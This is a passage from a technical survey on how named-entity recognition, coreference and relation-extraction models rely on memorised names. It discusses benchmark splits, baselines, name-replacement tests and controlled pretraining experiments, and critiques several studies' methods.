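The first condition keeps the task fair, since a model can't be expected to express a relation that is absent from its training data. The second removes the benefit of repeating memorised facts. With both conditions applied, only one short sentence in the test set also occurred in training.

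| | Original split (BLEU) | New split (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Input copied unchanged | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Best plain model | 77.5 | 6.7 |
| Best model that can copy words from the input | 87.5 | 25.0 |

On the new split, both models did far worse than a program that returns its input unchanged. Missing vocabulary was one reason, in addition to memorised facts. The training set now contained only 62 per cent of the test set's vocabulary, down from 96 per cent, and a model that can't copy can't produce a word outside its own vocabulary. The model with copying avoids that problem, so its fall from 87.5 to 25.0 better indicates how much the old score had depended on familiar facts. In a manual check of the short sentences it produced from 20 long ones in each split, 46 of 51 were correct on the original split and 11 of 54 on the new one.

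Splits by name work in much the same way. In *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made such a split for systems that recommend hotels and restaurants from a database. They listed the entities in the systems' target replies, ranked them by frequency, and divided the list into training entities and test entities. They then assigned each dialogue to the training or test set according to the entity in its reply. The share of all distinct entities that occur in both sets fell from 78 to 30 per cent in MultiWOZ, a standard dialogue benchmark, and from 15.3 to 2 per cent in a second one, SMD. Because these figures count distinct entities, they are not comparable with the share of test mentions seen in training.

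Three earlier systems lost 8.5 to 8.7 F1 points on MultiWOZ, while Yang and colleagues' own system, which looks for a chain of database facts to support each answer, lost 4.4. On SMD, the earlier systems lost about 5.5 points and the new one 3.4. The SMD losses were more than half as large as those on MultiWOZ, which is odd because overlap fell by only 13 points on SMD, compared with 48 on MultiWOZ. The new splits also had 20 to 24 per cent fewer training dialogues, and dividing a list ranked by frequency tends to put common entities on one side and rare ones on the other. Both probably contributed to the drop, along with the reduced overlap.

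Benchmarks built in 2026 still use this method, with zero overlap where possible. *IRC-Bench* (2026) asks models to identify an entity from indirect clues in someone's reminiscences. Its makers assigned 70 per cent of the entities to training, 10 per cent to tuning and 20 per cent to testing, and confirmed that no entity appeared in more than one set. This ensures that fine-tuned models are never tested on an entity that was an answer in the training set. The models may still have read about the entity in pretraining, but the makers don't count that as a leak, because knowing about the entity is part of the task.

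### Tests that leave the split alone

New splits require retraining every model. Scoring the seen, partly seen and unseen names of an existing test set separately, as Taillé and colleagues did, takes less computation and works on any model whose fine-tuning data are available. A large gap between the groups is a warning sign, though it doesn't identify the cause. Question-answering researchers have used the same grouping for whole questions and for answers.

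The result depends on how well entities are matched to the training text, because one entity can have several names. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a language model trained on synthetic text generated from a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. To test it on unfamiliar subjects, the researchers picked 600 entities whose articles were not in that set. A search of the training text found 298 of their titles. Searching for alternative names as well raised the number of entities found to 360, so 240 were completely absent.

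A lookup baseline shows how much of a score memory alone can achieve. If it does well, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that reads well from one that memorises well. If it does badly, a neural network may still score well from memory by combining several memorised cues or applying a label to similar words. In the noun-compound study, the lookup scored only 0.319 on the random split, yet the word-based model was clearly relying on familiar words. Lookup is also a quick way to check a new split, where it should do no better than guessing.

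A random label gives an even purer test of memory, because a classifier has nothing to learn except which word has which label. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes earlier work by Bisazza and Tump, who found that a classifier could predict a random property of words with high accuracy if the same words occurred in training and testing. This shows that a classifier can memorise, but not how much it memorises when the labels make sense.

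Researchers use partial-input tests to look for cues in one part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers cut every training and test example down to the chosen part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. For relation extraction, the part could be the two names without the sentence. A high score shows that a model could pass the benchmark without reading the rest of the input, but not that a model trained on the full input does so, because the procedure tests the data and not that model.

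A low score is even easier to misread. Feng and colleagues made a version of SNLI, the inference dataset, with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral, and A with F meant contradiction. Every code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone revealed the label. A model given both sentences can score 100 per cent by using only the code words.

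Real data contain milder versions of this. A BERT model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 per cent, which fixed 15 per cent of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was *camera*. People can't tell from *camera* whether a boy is crying, but children in SNLI's premises tend to smile at cameras, and the model correctly answered *contradiction*.

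Name replacement tests a particular trained model. The researcher takes a test item, replaces a name with another of the same type so that the correct answer stays the same, and compares the predictions. If the prediction changes, the model was using something about the name itself. Studies of name recognition and coreference replace names or whole mentions in this way, and some studies of relation extraction swap the two entities of a relation.

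A model's answers can change after a name is replaced even if it hasn't memorised a label for that name. Replacing *Paris* with *Lima* in a sentence about the capital of France makes the sentence false, and a new first name can clash with a later *she*. Any change to a text may also disturb a model a little. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disturbance in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using 91 questions that a language model had answered wrongly. Each question asked which of two people fitted a description. When the researchers blanked out the phrase that most favoured the wrong person, the share of correct answers rose from 37.9 to 52.4 per cent. Blanking out a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0 per cent, so the chosen phrase was misleading the model. When they also blanked out the phrase that favoured the right person, the share fell to 25.9 per cent, but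 it fell to a similar level, 27.7 per cent, with random phrases of the same length.

Name replacement needs a similar control. Swapping a name seen in training for another seen name with the same label shows how much the swap alone lowers performance. Any further drop when the new name is unseen is more likely to come from the model's reliance on memorised names, provided that the two replacement names are equally common and natural in the sentence.

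### The dispute over random splits

Many benchmarks have a standard split that their makers or early users chose and everyone now reuses. This makes scores comparable, but after years of competition on one test set, a new system may win because it suits that test set's peculiarities. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, reran six programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, each of which had been reported as the best of its time. On the standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles, each newer program beat the one before. They then made 20 random splits of the same articles. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but one program, the Stanford tagger, was significantly better than its predecessor on only one of the 20. On a version of the data with more careful annotation, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20. They recommended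 testing any claimed improvement on multiple random splits.

Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, *asbestos* occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set, and random shuffling evens out such differences. But shuffling also puts sentences from the same article, along with the article's names, into both training and test sets, which is a drawback for studying memory.

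Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits make systems look better than they are. They compared several ways of splitting the data for seven tasks. One put the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. For another, they turned each sentence into a point in space, picked a point at random, and used its nearest neighbours as the test set. This approximates the split with the greatest Wasserstein distance, a measure of the work needed to reshape one set of points into another. They judged these splits against new samples that users would expect a system to handle, such as another newspaper's articles or the following year's headlines.

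To compare tasks, they calculated the share of a guessing baseline's errors that the system removed, r = (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *s* is the system's score and *b* the baseline's. A value of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no better than guessing. The results for the five tasks with this measure were:

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Split by distance | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
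| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Detecting which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

The random split overestimated performance on the new sample in all seven tasks. The split by distance came closest on average, but still overestimated performance in four of the seven. It can also underestimate performance, as it did with emojis. Rankings also changed between the random splits and the new sample. Removing one component from the part-of-speech program lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

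A split by time puts texts from before a certain date in the training set and later ones in the test set. Søgaard and colleagues trained one model to write headlines on news from 1994 to 1998 and another on news from 1999 to 2003, then tested both on news from 2004. On a measure of shared word pairs, the model trained on older news scored 0.161 and the other scored 0.208, while copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. Using training data that was five years older removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. This was partly due to spelling, as *US* had been replacing *U.S.* in headlines. New names would also lower the score, so a drop over time can't be attributed to names without further checks.

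The two sides were answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether one system's lead over another was an accident of the split, and repeated random splits are a sensible way to find out. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later extended this approach, using repeated splits of several datasets to estimate the probability that one system is better than another or that the two are practically equal. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a system will do on text from elsewhere, and they are right that random splits are misleading for that purpose. However, their new samples differ from the training data in topic, style and sometimes annotation as well as in names, so their results don't measure memorisation either. Splits by distance have the same weakness, since sentences that are far apart can still share a name.

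Splits by date have become more popular as training sets have grown. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on a geopolitical crisis that took place after every model's training had ended, and each question came with only the information available at that point in the crisis. The questions and answers can't have been in the training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But most of the countries and leaders involved were in that data, so this kind of test doesn't rule out remembered associations with their names.

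### Does a lower score on unseen names prove memorisation?

Suppose a name recogniser finds 90 per cent of the seen names in a test set and 70 per cent of the unseen ones. The unseen names may be harder to recognise, so memory may not account for the whole 20-point gap.

Unseen names are usually rarer than seen ones, since a common name is likely to have appeared in the training set. Rare names also tend to be rare in pretraining data, so a model has learned less about them for reasons unrelated to the labelled data. Some unseen names are longer, and one wrong word makes the whole name count as an error. If a model labels each word correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get 95 per cent of one-word names right but only 77 per cent of five-word names, an 18-point gap that involves no memorisation. Unseen names may also be more ambiguous, as when a surname is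 also an ordinary word. Finally, annotators may have made more mistakes on names they didn't know, and a model that labels such a name correctly is then marked wrong.

The gap can be written as a sum. Let *S*₁ be the score on the seen names, *S*₀ the score the model would have had on the same names if they had been missing from training, and *U*₀ the score on the unseen names. Then

*S*₁ − *U*₀ = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*S*₀ − *U*₀)

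The first bracket is the effect of having seen the names, and the second is the difference in difficulty. If the recogniser would have found 82 per cent of the seen names without training on them, memory accounts for 8 of the 20 points and difficulty for 12. An ordinary test set can't be used to measure *S*₀, because nobody trained the model without those names.

Researchers can reduce the second bracket by comparing names that are alike in other ways. *It's All Training* matched its 600 outside entities to 500 from the training articles by type and by daily page views, with medians of 213 and 186. The model declined to answer for about 67 per cent of the outside entities and 20 per cent of the others, a gap too large for a difference in popularity to explain easily. But matching is hard, as a second comparison shows. Among the outside entities, the model declined less often if the name occurred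 somewhere in its training text. OLMoE, which another group trained on other data, also declined less often for those same names. Mentions in the first model's training text can't have helped OLMoE, so the mentioned entities must have been better known in general.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) accounted for difficulty more directly. It measured how predictable each book excerpt was by the prediction errors of a model that had not trained on the excerpts. It then formed 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, balanced for predictability, and repeated each group a different number of times in training, from once to 128 times. This balancing controls for everything that makes a text predictable to that model, but not for mistakes in labels.

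Differences in difficulty can also hide memorisation. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared questions about cause and effect using sentences from the Pile, a large pretraining collection, with questions using newer sentences. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. This result alone proves little, because memory might have helped on old sentences that happened to be harder. The paper also compared the original sentences with paraphrases, which keep the content the same, and again found no significant difference. Together, these results make a reasonable case that the models gained little from having read the exact sentences.

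### Keeping the test items fixed

A better design keeps the test items the same and varies whether their names were in the training data. If chance decides which names go in, the seen and unseen groups will be equally rare, long, ambiguous and badly annotated on average, and the second bracket disappears. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* describes a simple version for single words:

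1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on the first half only.
3. Count a word as seen if it occurs only in the first half, and as unseen if it occurs only in the second. Ignore all other words.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on seen and unseen words in the usual test set, and repeat with new random halves.

The researchers applied this to classifiers that predict a Czech word's part of speech from the internal representations of a translation model. A simple classifier trained on 50 sentences, using representations that are the same wherever a word occurs, was right on 98.5 per cent of the seen words and 74.3 per cent of the unseen ones. When it was trained on 30,000 sentences, using representations that depend on the whole sentence, the figures were 95.8 and 95.9 per cent. A more flexible classifier given the same contextual representations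 and sentences had a gap of 1.6 points between seen and unseen words. Memorisation therefore depended heavily on the set-up, and in one case there was no sign of it.

However, common words hardly ever qualify as unseen. If a word occurs in *k* training sentences, the probability that all of them fall in the second half is about (1/2)^*k*. For a word in 10 sentences, that is roughly 1 in 1,000. A name like *Baghdad*, which appears in hundreds of sentences, would never qualify.

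A controlled split can separate memory from the task by assigning names instead of sentences. The researcher divides the names at random into groups A and B, trains one model without any mention of the names in A and another without those in B, and tests both on the same sentences. Each name is then in one model's training data but not the other's. It is better to replace the excluded names with invented ones than to delete whole sentences, which would also remove the contexts in which the names occur. The extra training run is practical in fine-tuning, where it may take a few hours, but usually not in pretraining.

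A higher score on names seen in training than on unseen names shows that exposure to a name helps. It doesn't show that the model ignores the context, since a model may read the sentence well and still do a little better on a name it knows. If the scores are equal, the test rules out only memory of the names, and the model could still be using another shortcut, such as capital letters.

Since 2025, several groups have applied the design to pretraining. The easiest method uses a random split that already exists. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) points out that the makers of the Pile divided its documents at random into training and test sets, and repeated some sources in training. Wikipedia articles in the training set were included three times, while those in the test set were left out. Because the articles were assigned at random, the difference in how well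 a model remembers the two sets is a fair estimate of the effect of including an article in training. The two sets are otherwise alike, which makes a random split poor at exposing memorisation but good for measuring memorisation of the documents themselves.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with small additions, including invented biographies and questions from well-known benchmarks. The researchers chose at random how many times each addition appeared, which for most datasets was 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Before training, they removed 7,540 documents that already contained some of this material, so that the counts would be accurate. The additions made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set, and the models'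 general abilities did not suffer. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. The models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

Other groups have reduced the computing such experiments need by running several at once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed many separate experiments in the training data of a single model. One experiment divided conversations at random into 29 conditions of 4,000 each and kept 34,907 out of training for comparison. Another removed 1,000 passages from the training data, but the model could still reproduce a considerable number of them word for word. Reciting a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on that exact passage, and even tests with long texts need a comparison group.

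*Memory Dial* (2026) repeated 50 test examples from each benchmark many times in training and kept the others out. With so few examples, chance could shift accuracy by 6 or 7 points, so comparing seen and unseen items is rather imprecise. But it also trained models with varying pressure to memorise but the same exposure. Comparing the same 50 examples across those models removes the differences in difficulty.

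These pretraining studies mostly randomise whole texts or test questions, but a famous person's name will still appear throughout the rest of the training data. Inventing people avoids this problem. Tong and colleagues made up 50 pairs of people, with each pair sharing four facts and differing in one. They trained three existing language models further on these facts. They varied how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other, and reversed the assignment for the second person. A shared fact fits both people equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

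The models still came to favour the person who had appeared with the fact more often, and the preference grew with the imbalance. On the researchers' scale, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the two names, it rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in the most affected model and from 0.002 to 0.064 in the least affected. Since the people were fictional and the facts mirrored, neither fame nor difficulty can explain the preference. Because the models differed so much, a result for one is a poor guide to how strongly another will depend on familiar names.

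## How much do name recognisers and coreference systems owe to names they have seen?

Augenstein and colleagues compared their memorising program, a lookup baseline, with three trained recognisers on seven collections of English text, from 1990s newswire to Twitter posts. Two of the recognisers, CRFSuite and Stanford NER, use hand-designed clues such as capital letters, word endings and neighbouring words. The third, SENNA, is a neural network that starts from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from a large body of unlabelled text.

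These are the F1 scores on the main test set of CoNLL-2003, where half of the names also occur in the training data:

| | All names | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline | 32.3 | | |
| CRFSuite | 84.8 | 91.8 | 81.0 |
| Stanford NER | 87.1 | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| SENNA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 89.5 |

The last two columns cover only real names, so marking ordinary words as names doesn't lower the scores in them. SENNA's overall score can therefore be lower than both of its other scores.

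The trained systems were clearly doing much more than looking names up, since the baseline found only 23 per cent of the names. But all three did worse on unseen names, and the gap was far wider on small, informal collections. On weblogs, Stanford NER found 78 per cent of the seen names and 13 per cent of the unseen ones. On one set of Twitter posts, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Those training sets had fewer than 1,000 names each, compared with about 20,000 in CoNLL-2003. (The paper's averages over all the collections are less reliable. For several collections, SENNA's unseen scores are identical to Stanford NER's seen scores, which looks like a copying error.)

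Augenstein and colleagues also argue that the baseline's score predicts how well trained systems do on a collection, and that memorisation must therefore account for a large part of their performance. The prediction is only rough, however. The baseline scored higher on a newswire collection than on a broadcast news collection (38.2 against 23.6), but Stanford NER scored much lower on the newswire (51.5 against 85.8).

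Seen names were not always easier to recognise. When the researchers trained Stanford NER on newswire from OntoNotes and tested it on CoNLL-2003, it scored 54.3 on seen names and 62.5 on unseen ones. They suggest this was partly because CoNLL-2003 contains many cricket reports, where unfamiliar names appear in very regular contexts. The two collections also had different annotation guidelines, so a label that was right in one could be wrong in the other.

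### Context helps most with new names

By 2020, recognisers could use pretrained language models, which represent a word differently depending on the sentence. Taillé and colleagues tested whether this made recognisers less dependent on familiar names. They kept the language models fixed and trained only a tagger on top, using CoNLL-2003. They compared these models with GloVe, an older set of embeddings that represents each word the same way in every sentence.

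A test of this kind depends on memory far more for some types of name than for others. In CoNLL-2003, 82 per cent of the location mentions in the test set were exact repeats from the training set, but only 14 per cent of the person mentions were. Another 43 per cent of the person mentions shared no significant word with any person in the training data.

| F1 after training on CoNLL-2003 | News, repeated names | News, new names | Social media, repeated names | Social media, new names |
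|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.1 | 81.1 | 53.9 | 13.3 |
| ELMo | 95.9 | 85.8 | 55.8 | 36.5 |
| BERT | 95.7 | 82.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |

On repeated names, the language models BERT and ELMo were barely better than GloVe. They helped more with new names, especially on social media. Even so, when the BERT-based tagger moved from news to social media, its score fell by 50 points on new names. It also fell by 38 points on repeated names, so a name's presence in the training data was not enough once the surrounding text changed.

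Taillé and colleagues isolated the contribution of context in a narrower experiment with ELMo, which first represents a word from its letters alone and then adjusts the result to fit the sentence. They tested both versions with a very simple tagger that gathered almost no context of its own. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, the adjustment raised F1 from 92.2 to 93.7 on repeated names and from 68.6 to 80.1 on new ones. Repeated names had less room for improvement, but the adjustment also closed a smaller share of their gap to a perfect score, about a fifth compared with more than a third for new names. Using context well therefore adds little to a recogniser's score on a benchmark full of repeated names.

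### What if *Putin* becomes *the united*?

When a name is new, a recogniser may use its context or its form, and comparing seen and unseen names doesn't show which. For example, a first name followed by a surname looks like a person, and a phrase ending in *Street* looks like a place. To separate these clues, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, replaced the names in a benchmark with random strings of words and retrained a BERT-based recogniser on the altered text.

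They used ACE2005, a collection that labels not only names but also descriptions such as *the president* and pronouns. Of its test mentions, 58.4 per cent also occurred in training. The researchers made two altered versions of the whole collection, training and test sets included:

1. In name permutation, every occurrence of a name becomes the same random string. *Putin* becomes *the united* throughout, so a training sentence has *the united* concluding two days of talks, and in a test sentence *the united* will face re-election. The form of the name is now useless, but a model can still memorise that *the united* is a person.
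2. In mention permutation, every single mention gets its own string. *Putin* is *the united* in the training sentence and *which girl* in the test sentence. Memorising strings no longer helps, and only the context is left.

| | Original text | Name permutation | Mention permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all mentions | 81.76 | 62.28 | 51.58 |
| Recall, seen mentions (%) | 89.1 | 76.3 | |
| Recall, unseen mentions (%) | 79.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

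BERT memorised arbitrary strings well. With name permutation, it still found 76.3 per cent of the seen mentions, and its precision on them hardly changed (82.5 per cent, compared with 83.4 on the original text). On unseen mentions, recall fell by 32 points. Much of the success on new names in ordinary text therefore comes from the form of the names, rather than from memory of particular names or understanding of the sentence. The experiment probably exaggerates this somewhat, because strings such as *the united* and *analysts* look like ordinary text and actively mislead a reader.

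The model trained with mention permutation (last row) did worse overall because it had no repeated names to recognise, but surprisingly it did better on unseen mentions. Its precision on them was also higher, at 49.4 per cent compared with 38.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that repeated names make a model less likely to learn from context.

Gradient starvation would produce this effect. With name permutation, the model soon labels *the united* confidently and learns little more from the sentences around it. Mention permutation never repeats a string, so every example continues to train the model to use the surrounding sentence.

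However, the two recall figures don't seem to cover the same test items. The 46.7 per cent applies only to mentions whose original names were missing from training. With mention permutation, nearly every mention in the test set is new, so the 54.0 per cent must apply to practically all of them. The precision and recall on its unseen mentions combine to an F1 of 51.6, which matches its score on the whole test set. That larger group includes mentions that were originally common names or pronouns, which may well appear in more typical sentences and be easier to label from context. The second model did better within each of the four entity types that Lin and colleagues report separately, so a different mix of types can't fully explain the difference, but the sentences could still differ in difficulty within a type. Scoring both models only on mentions whose original names were absent from training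 would settle the matter.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues kept only some of the training sentences, duplicated them, and replaced the names in the copies with names from the sentences they had removed. For people, organisations and political places such as countries, performance stopped improving significantly once they kept about 30 per cent of the sentences. They take this to mean that a pretrained model needs few examples to learn the useful contexts. It could equally mean that a model that has seen all the names stops learning from new contexts, as their own conclusion about repeated names would lead us to expect.

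They also checked their findings on real Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books. Titles have little regular form, since almost any phrase can be one (*Gone with the Wind*, for example), and only 27 per cent of the test mentions appeared in the 5,000 training sentences. BERT found 86.3 per cent of the seen titles and 71.1 per cent of the unseen ones. This 15-point gap is wider than the 10 points on the original ACE2005, but only half the 30 points with name permutation. Real titles still have capital letters, and Wikipedia often introduces them with helpful phrases such as *in the film*.

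### Names that change their label

If recognisers rely on memorised labels, a name that had a different label in training should be harder for them than a name that did not appear in training at all. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) grouped the test names of CoNLL-2003 by their labels in the training data in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*. In their example, *Chelsea* is labelled as a person six times in training and as an organisation four times. Some test names appear in training only under a different label.

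The table gives F1 for taggers with three kinds of word representation: BERT, GloVe, and random starting values with no pretraining.

| How the training data label the name | BERT | GloVe | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always as in the test | 97.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 |
| In several ways, mostly as in the test | 95.2 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| In several ways, mostly not as in the test | 86.7 | 81.3 | 73.5 |
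| Only in other ways | 77.8 | 57.8 | 38.0 |
| Name absent from training | 92.4 | 87.2 | 66.4 |

With BERT, names that appeared in the training data only with a different label scored 15 points lower than names that didn't appear there at all. With the other two representations, the difference was almost 30 points. Memorising the wrong label can explain this gap, but rarity can't, because the names absent from training are probably the rarer ones.

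Memorisation isn't the only possible explanation for low scores on names that had only other labels in training. A name with several uses is harder to label whether or not a model has seen it. Fu and colleagues also warn that this group attracts annotation errors, since an unexpected label is sometimes a mistake. They corrected 65 sentences in the test set and 14 in the training set, which raised the overall F1 of four recognisers by 0.7 to 0.9 points. A few dozen wrong labels could matter much more in a small group of names. The pattern was also inconsistent on social media posts, where BERT scored 34.7 on names with only other labels in training and 41.9 on names absent from training, but ELMo scored 44.2 and 43.3.

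### People find unfamiliar names harder too

People provide a useful check on the gap between seen and unseen names because they haven't trained on the benchmark's labels. In *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition*, nine people each marked the artists and works in 600 requests for music recommendations from Reddit, with capital letters and most punctuation removed. The participants could not look anything up. The researchers wrote the reference answers using the original posts and search engines.

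BERT and the human participants had similar F1 scores on artists, 0.80 and 0.77, but made different mistakes. People were more often right when they marked something, with a precision of 82 per cent on artists and 78 per cent on works, compared with 79 and 67 for BERT. BERT missed less:

| Recall (%) | Familiar artists | Unfamiliar artists | Familiar works | Unfamiliar works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
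| BERT | 86 | 74 | 81 | 69 |
| People | 77 | 63 | 74 | 66 |

A name counted as familiar to BERT if it occurred in the model's fine-tuning data or was prominent enough in Wikipedia, which was part of its pretraining text. Unfamiliar names were new to both BERT and the participants.

BERT's recall was 12 points lower on unfamiliar names for both artists and works. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that memorisation plays a role, but people's recall also dropped, by 14 points for artists and 8 for works. Some of that drop must come from their general knowledge of music, since they probably knew many of the names BERT knew. The rest probably comes from how the requests are worded. For example, the last three words of "anything similar to some people say" are a title, but nothing in the sentence marks them as one.

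So a gap of this size isn't evidence of a fault found only in machines. It also makes human performance a poor target for this task.

### Fine-tuned language models in 2026

Developers can now have a large language model rewrite a sentence with tags around the names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to do this. The best reached an F1 of 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, slightly above the earlier systems in the comparison. To test whether the models relied on memorised labels, the researchers replaced the four label names with the letters A to D and fine-tuned the models again. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", the label for the two people became B and the label for *Czech* became D.

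In one version, the instructions explained the letters, while in the other, the models had to learn their meaning from the training examples. Average F1 changed by −0.17 points with explanations and +0.01 without them. On CleanCoNLL, a corrected edition of the benchmark, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. The researchers conclude that the models recognise entities rather than rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

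The conclusion doesn't follow, because the letters are consistent. *Havel* is B in training and B in the test, so a model can memorise the new pair as easily as the old one. The lookup baseline shows this exactly. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the number of times name *x* has label *y* in the training data. The baseline answers with the *y* that has the highest count. If the researchers rename every label *y* as π(*y*), in training and test alike, the new counts are

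*c*′(*x*, π(*y*)) = *c*(*x*, *y*)

The highest count now belongs to the renamed version of the old answer, which is also the new correct answer. All correct predictions remain correct and F1 does not change, so a program that only memorises would pass this test.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that the models don't need familiar label words such as *person*, so their success can't depend on having seen *Havel* next to such a word in pretraining. This leaves open whether they memorise labels during fine-tuning. Scoring seen and unseen names separately, or replacing the names instead of the labels, would be a better test.

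The paper's error analysis suggests that associations with names still matter. In CoNLL-2003, *Permian* in "Permian cash prices" counts as miscellaneous because the guidelines put words derived from place names in that category. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters labelled it a location. The researchers attribute this to what the model had learned about the Permian region, though they didn't test that explanation. Choosing the wrong type accounted for 38.2 per cent of this model's errors and 29.0 per cent of an older BERT-based system's. The older system's most common error was missing a name altogether, which accounted for 45.5 per cent of its errors but 13.7 per cent of Llama's.

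*Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark, does separate seen names from unseen ones, and its results are very different. It uses the text of the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient epic. Its makers chose test verses that contain rare names, so about half of the test mentions are unseen. The table gives the models' recall when they had to distinguish five broad types.

| Recall (%) | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
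| MuRIL, a BERT-like model for Indian languages, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion), fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion), five solved examples | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, five solved examples | 86.3 | 67.2 |

The fine-tuned models missed around three quarters of the unseen names, which the benchmark's makers interpret as heavy reliance on memorisation. The models also made frequent errors on names with a less common type, which suggests the same reliance.

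The names are also hard in themselves. *Padārtha* counts epithets as names, so a model has to link *Vṛkodara*, "he of the voracious appetite", to the hero Bhīma. It also counts a name as seen only if the exact form occurs in training. Sanskrit nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so some names counted as unseen may be seen names with a different ending. The two rows for Gemma suggest how much this matters, because the model already had a gap of 33 points between seen and unseen names before any fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from the solved examples, which the researchers picked for their similarity to each test verse and which could contain the same name, but most of it probably reflects the difficulty of the names.

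Fine-tuning widened the gap between Gemma's recall on seen and unseen names to 50 points. Recall rose by 17.7 points on seen names and by 0.7 on unseen ones, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned particular names. But its overall precision also rose, from 48 to 79 per cent, so it had learned something else as well. Not all of the change is due to training, because the set-ups with and without fine-tuning asked for answers in different formats.

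Context could have helped more than it did. *Padārtha* trained one classifier on the names alone and another on the surrounding words alone. On the test mentions, the surrounding words improved predictions, but the names made them worse, on average, than having no input at all. Gemini had much better recall on unseen names without fine-tuning, though the epic is freely available and may have been in its pretraining data.

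These results are compatible with the high scores on CoNLL-2003. Half of the CoNLL-2003 names are repeats, and many of the rest have the regular form of English names. *Padārtha* offers much less of either kind of help, but if a model had learned to recognise names from context, its score should have fallen less.

### Coreference

A coreference system links expressions rather than assigning types to names, so it can memorise which expressions belong together. If *Clinton* and *the president* refer to the same person throughout the training articles, a system may also link them in an article about a different president. The risk is greatest when a system relies mainly on lexical features, the actual words of the mentions.

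Taillé and colleagues compare their findings with two papers by Moosavi and Strube on this problem. *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution* (2017) raised the issue of overlap in CoNLL-2012, a standard coreference benchmark built from OntoNotes. Neural systems scored well above an older system based on hand-written rules on the benchmark, but their lead faded away on text from other sources.

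The rule-based system is a good comparison because it has no training names to remember. If the new text were simply harder, both kinds of system should do worse, so the neural systems' shrinking lead suggests that they had learned things that helped only on the benchmark. Those things could have been names, but they could also have been other words, a style of writing, or the annotators' habits in deciding what counts as a mention.

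Name replacement would narrow this down, but for coreference it has to cover the whole document. Replacing *Victoria Chen* with another woman's name throughout keeps every correct link, including the one to *her*. Changing only one of several mentions would break the links the test is meant to check.

In a follow-up paper in 2018, Moosavi and Strube gave neural systems additional information about each mention, such as its gender, part of speech and entity type, to help them cope with unfamiliar text. Taillé and colleagues point out that this information comes from other trained models, which also rely on particular words. The entity types come from a name recogniser, and if it fails to mark a new surname as a person, the coreference system has less evidence for linking that surname to *she*.

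## Do relation extractors read the sentence or recognise the names?

The two names given to a relation extractor can be enough to reveal the relation between them. A model that has memorised that American Airlines is a unit of AMR Corp. can return that answer for any sentence that mentions both, even one that only places them in the same building. In many benchmarks, the two names are also already marked, so the model only has to pick a relation from a fixed list or answer that there is none.

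### What the names give away

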